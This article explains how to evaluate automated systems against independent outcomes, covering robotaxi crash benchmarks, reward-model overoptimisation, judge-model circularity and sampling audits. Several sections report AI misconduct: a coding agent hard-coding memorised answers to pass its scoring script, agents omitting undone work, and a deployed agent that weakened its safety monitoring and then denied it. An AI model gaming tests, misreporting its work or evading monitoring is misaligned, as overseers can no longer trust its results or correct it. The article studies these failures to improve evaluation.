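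The next step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose human-driven cars have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive half their miles in each. Their average is 4. If a robotaxi fleet drives 80% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

A fleet with a rate of 4.6 would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it.

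Waymo adjusts for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Multiplying each human crash rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. The table's counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are approximate and account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts, but not for errors in the benchmark.

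| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction in injury crashes would be 74% without the correction for unreported crashes. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the corrected reduction. The serious-injury result depends on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would still be about 90%.

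Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear collisions the numbers were 169 and 88, and those 88 were nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, since Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a finding that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do. It is unclear whether Waymo's braking contributes to these crashes. NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking that led to rear-end collisions, and Cruise had to correct its software. California's new braking reports won't show whether Waymo's commercial service has a similar problem, because they cover only cars under testing permits.

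Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count without making the driving any safer, because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and carried passengers for only 32.3 million of them. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians when human drivers would have had about 93.

### What outsiders can check

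Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, so anyone can look up the reports and recount the crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own count for *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the reports that all companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

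Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, chance variation in Waymo's count gives an interval of about 59% to 75% for that reduction. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. For example, they left out a crash if someone complained of pain but then walked away.

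The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. These results cover different outcomes and periods, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's smaller gap. If people there report fewer minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is also unusually high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 1.95 in Phoenix, but the reduction would still be 80% if that benchmark were halved.

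The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, so the result can't be extended to freeway driving. Quartz (2026) mentions a similar objection from analysts that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Insurance claims offer another check because the people who file them are usually outside the company and want to be paid. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. But liability claims depend on who was at fault, so they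 can't replace a count of all crashes.

None of these checks verifies the mileage. IIHS had to use Waymo's figure, and couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless miles. Outsiders can't check exactly which streets the cars used either, and the adjustment for location depends on this. Lin and colleagues, who propose an "evaluation contract" that sets out such assumptions in advance, point out that the operator often has both the best data and an interest in the result. California's mileage reports will help, since 55% of Waymo's driverless miles so far have been in that state. The figures will still come from Waymo, but it will have to give them to a regulator that can restrict its fleet.

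### Tesla's miles per crash

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot and one per 702,000 miles for the United States as a whole. These figures make Autopilot look nine times safer than the average driver.

Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, which it said usually happens at about 12 mph or more. It included crashes in which Autopilot had switched off up to five seconds before the impact, so handing control back to the driver in that time couldn't improve its figure. It also counted crashes that other drivers caused. But the national figure came from police-reported crashes, including many in which no airbag deployed, and people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

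An invented example shows how much these two differences can matter. Suppose all cars have 0.5 police-reported crashes per million miles on highways and 2.5 on other roads, and a driver-assistance system changes neither rate. The average driver does 30% of their miles on highways:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.9 crashes per million miles

People who have the system on are on a highway 95% of the time:

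0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.6 crashes per million miles

If a third of these crashes deploy an airbag, the company counts 0.2 per million miles. It can then advertise one crash per 5 million miles, compared with one per 526,000 for the average driver. The system appears more than nine times safer even though it has no effect. Tesla's comparison could therefore look much the same if Autopilot had no effect, though the example doesn't show that it has none.

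In November 2025 Tesla published separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more advanced driver-assistance system. The figures distinguish major from minor collisions and highways from other roads, which addresses part of the criticism. Tesla reported about 5 million miles per major collision with the system on, compared with about 700,000 for all American drivers.

Matching the roads and crashes doesn't remove the driver's influence on the figures. Drivers choose when to use the system, may switch it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, and prevent some crashes by taking over. Tesla can reasonably reply that it sells a system for supervised use, so its customers need to know the combined record of driver and software. That record can't show how safely the software would drive alone. Because Tesla doesn't publish data on the underlying trips and crashes, outsiders can't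 repeat the calculation with better-matched drivers.

### Counting deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are rare enough that even a large fleet has few to count. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about

e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show that a fleet's rate is below 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for 2023, the fleet needs

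3 / 1.26 × 100 million ≈ 240 million miles

with no deaths at all. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was lower, at 1.20, which raises the requirement to 250 million miles. At 1.1, the low end of the range since 2014, it would be about 273 million.

Waymo has driven about that far, but the rule of three no longer applies after a single death, even if another driver caused it. By June 2026, companies had reported two deaths in automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA, according to the California Assembly's paper. If both were in crashes with Waymo's driverless cars, the upper limit would be about 6.3/n, and Waymo would need about 525 million miles to show a rate below 1.20. The national rate is also not closely comparable to Waymo's, because it includes rural roads and freeways and divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles.

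Serious-injury crashes are more useful than fatal ones for now because there are more of them to compare. They are probably a good proxy for deaths, though a fleet could prevent most serious injuries without preventing deaths at the same rate.

Waymo's total also combines several years of driving with different versions of its software, so a dangerous update could go unnoticed in the average. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was better than human drivers. The fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the second quarter of 2026, so this would take under a month if every car had the update. The same test for deaths would take well over a year.

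## Judging language models and agents scored by their own graders

Police and insurers keep car crash records that carmakers can't edit, but nobody keeps a comparable record of whether a chatbot's answers were right or an AI agent's code was any good. Developers therefore build graders to score a model's work during training, and often use them to score the finished model too.

### How a grader trains a model

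One common grader is a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each answer a number r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, 73% of people are predicted to choose A. Developers then use reinforcement learning, the method behind the driving software with the tiny crash penalties, to train the language model to produce answers with a higher r. They can also grade answers with a *judge model*, a language model given written grading instructions. For code, they can use automated tests that run the program and check its results.

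When developers use the same grader to train and evaluate a language model or agent, the grader's score is the objective function, and its mistakes affect both training and evaluation. If a reward model overrates long answers, training makes the answers longer, and the same reward model then scores the extra length as an improvement.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested how far a developer can optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model against a proxy, and then scored its answers with the gold model, which had not been used in the optimisation.

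The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The simplest method they tried was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy liked best. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) The peak is at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 1,400 raises d to 2.5 and lowers the gold score to 0.94, even though the proxy rates the winner more highly.

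This is worse than the optimizer's curse, where the best of 1,000 versions was still better than the best of 100. Larger proxy models did better, as did proxies trained on more comparisons. Because the gold model was a stand-in for human judges, the experiment doesn't show where the peak would be with real ones. But a developer who watched only the proxy's score couldn't have known when to stop.

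### A judge that grades its own choices

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call it *circularity* when a judge model's signals leak into the system it later evaluates. They studied entries to a 2024 competition for search systems, in which a judge model called Umbrela rated each document's relevance to a query.

The researchers used Umbrela to re-sort each system's results. The re-sorted results scored better on human assessors' ratings, so it makes sense to build the judge into a search engine. But when Umbrela also graded the re-sorted results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on human ratings.

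Umbrela also ranked 18% of system pairs in the opposite order from the human assessors, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Anyone with both kinds of grade can repeat this check. With 20 systems, which make 190 pairs, 18% would mean about 34 pairs in the wrong order. These pairs are best counted separately for systems that used the judge and systems that didn't, because a judge also makes ordinary mistakes unrelated to circularity.

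Automatic measures can rank systems as people do and still disagree with people about individual answers. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, but their correlations with people's ratings of single answers were as low as 0.12. A developer who trained a system on the weakest measure's grades for single answers would be using grades barely related to people's ratings.

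Judge models also tend to favour text from their own model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judge models and excluding any related to the system under test. That should help, but different companies train their models on much of the same text, so the judges may share a bias.

### An agent that memorised the answers

An agent that can see its test results may fit its code to them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write software that uses a rough transcript to identify which Quran verses someone has recited. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour, during which it edited the program, ran a scoring script on 258 recordings and kept the changes that lowered the error score.

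Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, which were largely memorised answers to particular recordings. The scoring script made this easy by printing the right answer after each mistake. Two of Codex's runs scored better than the researchers' answer key, which had inconsistent labels for two recordings.

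In a second study, the researchers held back 107 recordings and told both agents they had done so. They also stopped printing the right answers and isolated the runs from one another. Memorised answers no longer appeared. In Codex's two lowest-scoring runs, its error was about 0.008 on the recordings it could see and about 0.08 on the held-back ones, so its internal score would have understated the error about tenfold.

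Codex still did better than Claude Code at identifying and splitting the held-back verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. Its total score was worse because in one run it mistook something else for a recitation. The test had only two recordings of that kind, so one mistake added 0.5 to the score. With three runs per agent and four changes made at once, the results don't show which change stopped the memorising or whether the two agents generally behave this way. The best program, which is now in use, had an error of 0.079 on the held-back recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it replaced.

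### One metric to optimise, one to audit and one to keep blind

A held-out test set works the first time, but if developers keep checking it and choosing the version that scores best, they start to select for luck on that test too. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three metrics to deal with this problem. It studies agents that repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a small language model and keep each edit that raises a score.

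The agent sees and optimises only the *in-loop metric*. A separate program reads the *audit metric* every ten rounds and can undo recent edits if the two metrics diverge too far. The researchers calculate the *blind metric* once, at the end, and nothing in the loop reads it. In one of the four tasks, the agent tried to make a small model better at school maths. The in-loop metric was accuracy on one set of word problems, the audit used harder maths and science questions, and the blind test used another set of word problems.

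The researchers then divided the gain on the audit or blind metric by the in-loop gain. These are the averages over the four tasks after 300 rounds:

| Method | Audit gain as a share of in-loop gain | Blind gain as a share of in-loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 44% | 41% |
| Loop that undoes edits after a bad audit | 67% | 62% |
| Full remedy | 79% | 74% |

The ordinary loop kept making the same few kinds of change, although the lines of code it edited looked as varied as before. The full remedy, which also steers the agent towards neglected kinds of change and rejects near-repeats, reduced the in-loop gain by less than 2%.

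Blind results were 3 to 5 percentage points below audit results for every method, including those that never read the audit metric, so reading that metric seems to have done little damage here. The researchers could establish this only because they had kept a third metric.

The 41% doesn't mean that the other 59% of the gain was false, because the metrics cover different questions. A real improvement of ten points in word problems needn't bring ten points in science. The comparison between methods is more convincing because it uses the same tests for all of them.

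The share can also mislead if the gains themselves are missing. As a control, He and colleagues applied random edits from a list that the agent had written in the first round. On the maths task, 74% of that gain carried over to the audit, the same share as for the full remedy. Multiplying each in-loop gain by its share gives the approximate gain on the audit:

random edits: 5.6 × 0.74 = 4.1 points

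ordinary loop: 11.7 × 0.38 = 4.4 points

full remedy: 11.5 × 0.74 = 8.5 points

By the in-loop metric, the ordinary loop was twice as good as random editing, but on the audit it was hardly better at all.

### Tests passed and work accepted

Maintainers can reject code that passes every test. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems graded by automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

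The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated the other 32% as a measure of variation among reviewers and divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. Adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and unadjusted rates were 35 points below.

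The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's own intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be about 16 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other. Some changes were rejected only for untidy code, while others failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

METR leaves open the possibility that the models could have done better. They got one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the code after a review. The newest of the five models dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution.

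In the *Remote Labor Index*, people compare an AI's work on whole freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The 240 projects include architecture, video and data analysis, and are worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% about eight months later. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about 4.6 points, so chance can't explain the rise.

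The index is much closer to the outcome than a test suite, although the evaluators only stand in for clients. The automation rate also leaves out cost. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project but limited the two other models in the test to $50, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.

Partial credit can make work look closer to acceptable than it is. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models earned 65% of the available marks. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

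### Time saved, as felt and as measured

An employer may accept AI-assisted work and still want to know whether the AI saved any time. The people who did the work can be badly wrong about this. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks with AI had taken 19% longer.

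METR (2026) has since reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers who had also been in the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these estimates of the savings are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 4.5 hours each and the other two to half an hour each. It saves 13 of 50 hours across all ten, or 26%. If the programmer keeps the last two out of the experiment, the measured saving is 4 of 40 hours, or 10%. Some programmers refused to take part, and others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

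Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but their answers are hard to trust. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey typically thought AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same script and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. The design avoids the problems caused by people refusing to work without AI and by the choice of tasks, but it covers only one task and doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

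### More code than software

Time saved on coding doesn't always lead to more software. Suppose a firm orders its developers to propose twice as many code changes with AI. They do, and the share of changes that the firm later reverses doesn't rise. That would be good evidence against a large increase in broken code. But developers can also meet the target by splitting one change into two, and the firm will reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault.

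MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarises a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that followed real software from coding to release. The study found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. If coding activity rose by 180%, each release involved about 2.2 times as much of it as before (2.8 / 1.3). App stores received more new releases, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

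Code review seems to be part of the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision, so part of the gain in coding never reached the finished software.

Flat downloads don't prove that the extra software is worthless. Users have limited time for new apps, and a program that a company writes for its own accountants will never appear in an app store. The company can check the value of such a program by, for instance, timing how long the accountants take to close the books, but not by counting code changes.

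### Asking the model whether it cheated

Agents often fail to mention work they haven't done, as the experiment with the unread files showed. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to correct this by training a model to add a separate report, after its answer, on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could change the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a shortcut. The model often confessed to misconduct that its answer had concealed, and training made these confessions modestly more honest.

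Confessions help evaluators decide which runs to inspect first. They can't provide an error rate, because a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised. A judge model graded the confessions during training, so a high honesty score is another internal score. Deployed agents also don't always admit what they have done. In October 2026 OpenAI described one that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

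Outside inspection can catch shortcuts that don't show up in a score. In the first study of Quran recitations, a script counted the verse numbers typed directly into the code. It found at least 19 in each of Codex's three programs and none in Claude Code's, although Codex's programs scored better.

Suppose two agents each pass 80% of their tasks, and an inspector finds that the first cheated in 1% of all its runs and the second in 50%. The first agent's honest success rate is between 79% and 80%. The second's is between 30% and 50%, depending on how many passes came from cheating. Codex stopped memorising answers when researchers redesigned their test, so a buyer can't assume that a cheating rate from one test applies to another. They need to inspect runs of their own task.

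Users could catch more errors if answers were easier to check, for example by citing evidence or flagging doubtful steps. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scores how easy answers are to check. They also gave three models the same instructions to help users check answers. One model followed them almost perfectly, while another didn't change at all.

### When an automated grader is good enough

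People can't grade the millions of answers that training requires. They also disagree with one another, and METR's maintainers disagreed with their own projects' past decisions. A judge model is fast and cheap, and if its version and instructions stay fixed, it can grade last year's system and this year's by the same standard. Developers usually check the judge against human grades before relying on it, but that check can become outdated.

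The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work from four older models, in line with the human figure of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
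| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed every good GPT-5.5 project, it must also have passed at least 12% of the bad ones:

(17.9 − 6.25) / (100 − 6.25) = 12.4%

The judge passed only about 3% of the older models' work, so its rate of false passes for them can't have been much above 3%. The rate for GPT-5.5 was therefore about four times as high, and no correction based on the older models would have fixed that.

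The Center explains that judging a project takes the same computer skills that agents still lack. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the picture didn't match it. Circularity may also have contributed. The Center has a critic agent review each project and send it back for improvement, so the finished work may already be adapted to score well with a similar judge.

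A better method is to have people grade a random sample of the new model's own work. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge then both grade another 500 answers chosen at random from the same model, and the judge passes 61% of them and the people 49%. The judge is 12 points too generous, so the estimate for the model is

60% − (61% − 49%) = 48%

If the judge and the people disagree on 16% of the sample, combining the judge's grades with 500 human grades gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The 500 human grades alone would give a margin of 4.4 points, and matching the combined method would take about 800 of them. The saving grows as the judge agrees with people more often. The sample has to include answers that the judge failed, and the people need enough time and the right software to find a fake.

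A judge can sometimes rank systems well even when its percentages are wrong. The Center's judge put the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help developers choose which versions to evaluate with people. Umbrela's rankings got worse once the search systems had used Umbrela to sort their results. A buyer who sees a judge model's ranking should ask whether any of the ranked systems learned from that judge. The developer needs a new sample of human judgments whenever the model, the judge or the kind of task changes.

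## Designing an independent outcome measurement

A buyer who can't rely on a system's own figures has to measure the outcome independently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build a system and what it does, so there may be no ready-made method to copy. The chain that bought the burglar alarm could measure the outcome in eight steps.

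1. Write down the claim. "The alarm works" is too vague to test. "In these 200 shops, the alarm cuts the value of goods lost to burglars by at least 10% within a year" can turn out to be false.
2. Name the outcome and who bears it. The chain loses the goods, but false alerts also wake shopkeepers and send guards to empty shops.
3. Find a record that someone makes outside the system. Stocktakes, insurance claims and police reports don't depend on the alarm's log. A stocktake also picks up shoplifting, and insurers don't hear about small losses, so it helps to use two records with different gaps.
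4. Sample the nights when the alarm stayed silent as well as those when it went off.
5. Have judges decide what happened on each night without seeing what the alarm did.
6. Choose a comparator, such as similar shops without the alarm.
7. Fix the analysis before any results come in.
8. Publish the score and the outcome side by side. For the alarm's second year, that would be 650 points, up from 300, and losses of $520,000, up from $500,000.

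Lin and colleagues call the document behind such a measurement an *evaluation contract*. It states what a reader must assume before treating operational data as evidence for a claim: how the measured outcome represents the capability, what counts as exposure, which conditions the claim covers, how events get into the data, and who has access to what. They put the claim first because people who start from the data they have tend to claim more than it can support.

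Lin and colleagues haven't tried the proposal on a real system, but even a blank line in such a document would show what information is missing. If nobody knows how many nights each alarm was switched on, for example, the chain can't calculate a rate. That information may be impossible to recover later, so Lin and colleagues want developers and regulators to plan the evaluation before deployment. Ish and colleagues would choose the metrics before anyone builds the system, because metrics that don't match the buyer's priorities make it harder to choose the best system.

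The second step usually means asking people. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) gives a school example in which staff and communities worry that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators turn that worry into behaviour they can observe, such as whether teachers still review the chatbot's material before using it. A test of the chatbot's accuracy would not measure this.

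### A sampling audit of a million posts

Suppose a platform's software checks 1,000,000 posts and flags 10,000 of them. An auditor draws a random sample of 1,000 flagged posts, and judges find that 950 broke the rules. In a random sample of 5,000 unflagged posts, they find 25 that the software missed. Scaling up gives

correctly flagged = 10,000 × 950 / 1,000 = 9,500

missed = 990,000 × 25 / 5,000 = 4,950

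recall = 9,500 / (9,500 + 4,950) = 66%

Checking only flagged posts could not reveal how many violations the software missed. Even if judges checked all 10,000 flagged posts, they would find the same 9,500 violations regardless of how many it had missed.

A sample with 25 misses is consistent with about 3,200 to 7,300 misses in total, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 75%. That range accounts only for sampling error in the unflagged posts, but sampling error in the flagged posts changes recall by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. If the auditor can check more posts, nearly all of the additional checks should go to unflagged ones.

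The miss rate of 0.5% looks precise, with a margin of error of only 0.2 points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), which criticises how vendors promote software for searching legal documents, warns that a sample's margin of error doesn't carry over to recall. Lawyers call the miss rate *elusion*, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the share of unreviewed documents that are wanted. Software that flagged nothing at all would have an elusion of only 1.4% here, so 0.5% is less impressive than it sounds.

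Small samples can make recall look perfect. An auditor who checked 100 unflagged posts would have a 61% chance of finding no misses and estimating recall at 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) points out that this gives people who evaluate their own software an incentive to check as little as possible. Publishing the confidence interval removes the advantage, because it shows that with no misses in 100 posts, the miss rate could still be 3% and recall could be as low as 24%.

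The auditor can narrow the range without more checks by concentrating on posts where misses are likely. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged posts scored just below the software's threshold. The auditor checks 1,000 of those and finds 100 misses, then checks 4,000 of the other 950,000 and finds 4:

just below the threshold: 40,000 × 100 / 1,000 = 4,000

the rest: 950,000 × 4 / 4,000 = 950

The total is again 4,950, but the range for recall narrows to about 59% to 70%. A simple random sample would need roughly 13,000 checks to get a range that narrow. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the four misses among the low-scoring posts, since each one represents about 240 others.

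*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) tested this method, called *stratified sampling*, on 1.7 million online comments. A filter built from ten keywords was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Using a trained model to sort the comments the filter let through into groups before sampling cut the labelling by up to half. A bad sorting model saves less work, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people judge every sampled comment and the auditor weights each group by its size. The auditor can therefore safely use the audited system's own scores to sort posts.

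### Judges who haven't seen the answer

People who see a system's answer tend to go along with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations, some of them after seeing labels that a language model suggested. The researchers took the majority view of five people as the right answer. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when judged against the answers of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when judged against the answers of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

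The judges also agreed with each other more when GPT-4's labels were already filled in. All five unanimously endorsed 38% of the labels, compared with 8% when they worked without suggestions. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if every judge saw the same suggestion. These judges were online workers doing a subjective task, and experts may be harder to sway.

The auditor can remove the flags and scores, and mix flagged and unflagged posts in one batch. A model can still help later. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's. Seeing it sometimes helped them notice examples they had overlooked.

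In the audit of a million posts, a second judge should also recheck all 25 apparent misses, because each post wrongly counted as a miss adds 198 to the estimated total. Rechecking just those posts can only lower the count, so the second judge needs to check some of the other 4,975 too.

### Three ways to introduce a system

Recall shows how much a system finds, but the chain also needs to know whether the alarm reduces losses. Suppose a second chain installs the alarm in 100 of its 200 shops, and average losses in those shops rise from $2,500 to $2,600. A before-and-after comparison suggests that the alarm made things worse. But burglary was rising across the region, and average losses in the other 100 shops rose from $2,500 to $2,900. The estimated effect is

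(2,600 − 2,500) − (2,900 − 2,500) = −$300 per shop

so the alarm appears to have prevented losses. How far the chain can trust that estimate depends on how it chose the 100 shops.

| Design | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised rollout: chance decides which shops get the alarm | Half the shops go without it during the trial | An alarm in one shop doesn't affect losses in another |
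| Staggered rollout: every shop gets the alarm, in random order | A slower launch, and no comparison once the last shop has it | As above, and the effect appears before the remaining shops get the alarm |
| Before and after: every shop gets the alarm at once | Very little | Nothing else that affects losses changed |

Managers often accept a staggered rollout more readily, because every shop eventually gets the alarm. If the order isn't random, as with Chicago's gunshot detectors, the evaluator must also assume that early and late shops would have followed the same trend without the alarm. The analysis should compare shops that have just got the alarm with those still waiting for it. Shops that got it long ago make a poor comparison, since their staff may still be learning to use it. A before-and-after comparison may be good enough when the effect is immediate and too large for anything else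 to explain, as when a task that took three days now takes three minutes.

Both kinds of rollout can mislead if the shops share guards. Extra alerts from shops with the alarm would delay visits to the others, raise losses there and make the alarm look better than it is. The chain can avoid most of this by randomising whole patrol areas. But shops in the same area tend to have good and bad years together, so each one adds less information. If an area has n shops and the correlation between their losses is ρ, the area is worth

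n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent shops. With 20 areas of 10 shops and a correlation of 0.05, the chain's 200 shops are worth about 138.

Before the rollout, the chain should write down its main outcome, the length of the trial, which shops it will exclude and how it will handle missing stocktakes. The researchers in the labelling experiment had predicted in their registered plan that suggestions would make people faster. Instead, people averaged 54 seconds per label without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, perhaps partly because the researchers had added a question about how helpful the suggestions were. A vendor without a registered plan could have left the timings out.

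### Four parts of independence

Calling an audit independent leaves open who defined the outcome, who held the data, who counted and who decided to publish. Three real studies divided these powers in very different ways:

| Study | Defined the outcome | Held the data | Counted | Decided to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers | IIHS | Regulators (crashes) and Waymo (miles) | IIHS | IIHS |
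| Studies of Facebook and the 2020 US election | Academics, within limits that Meta set | Meta | Meta staff and academics | Academics, but Meta could object on legal or privacy grounds |
| Investigation of an OpenAI security breach | Seven questions agreed in advance | OpenAI | Three outside researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers in the election project had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project for three years, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics took no money from Meta and controlled the design and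 interpretation, but that Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data.

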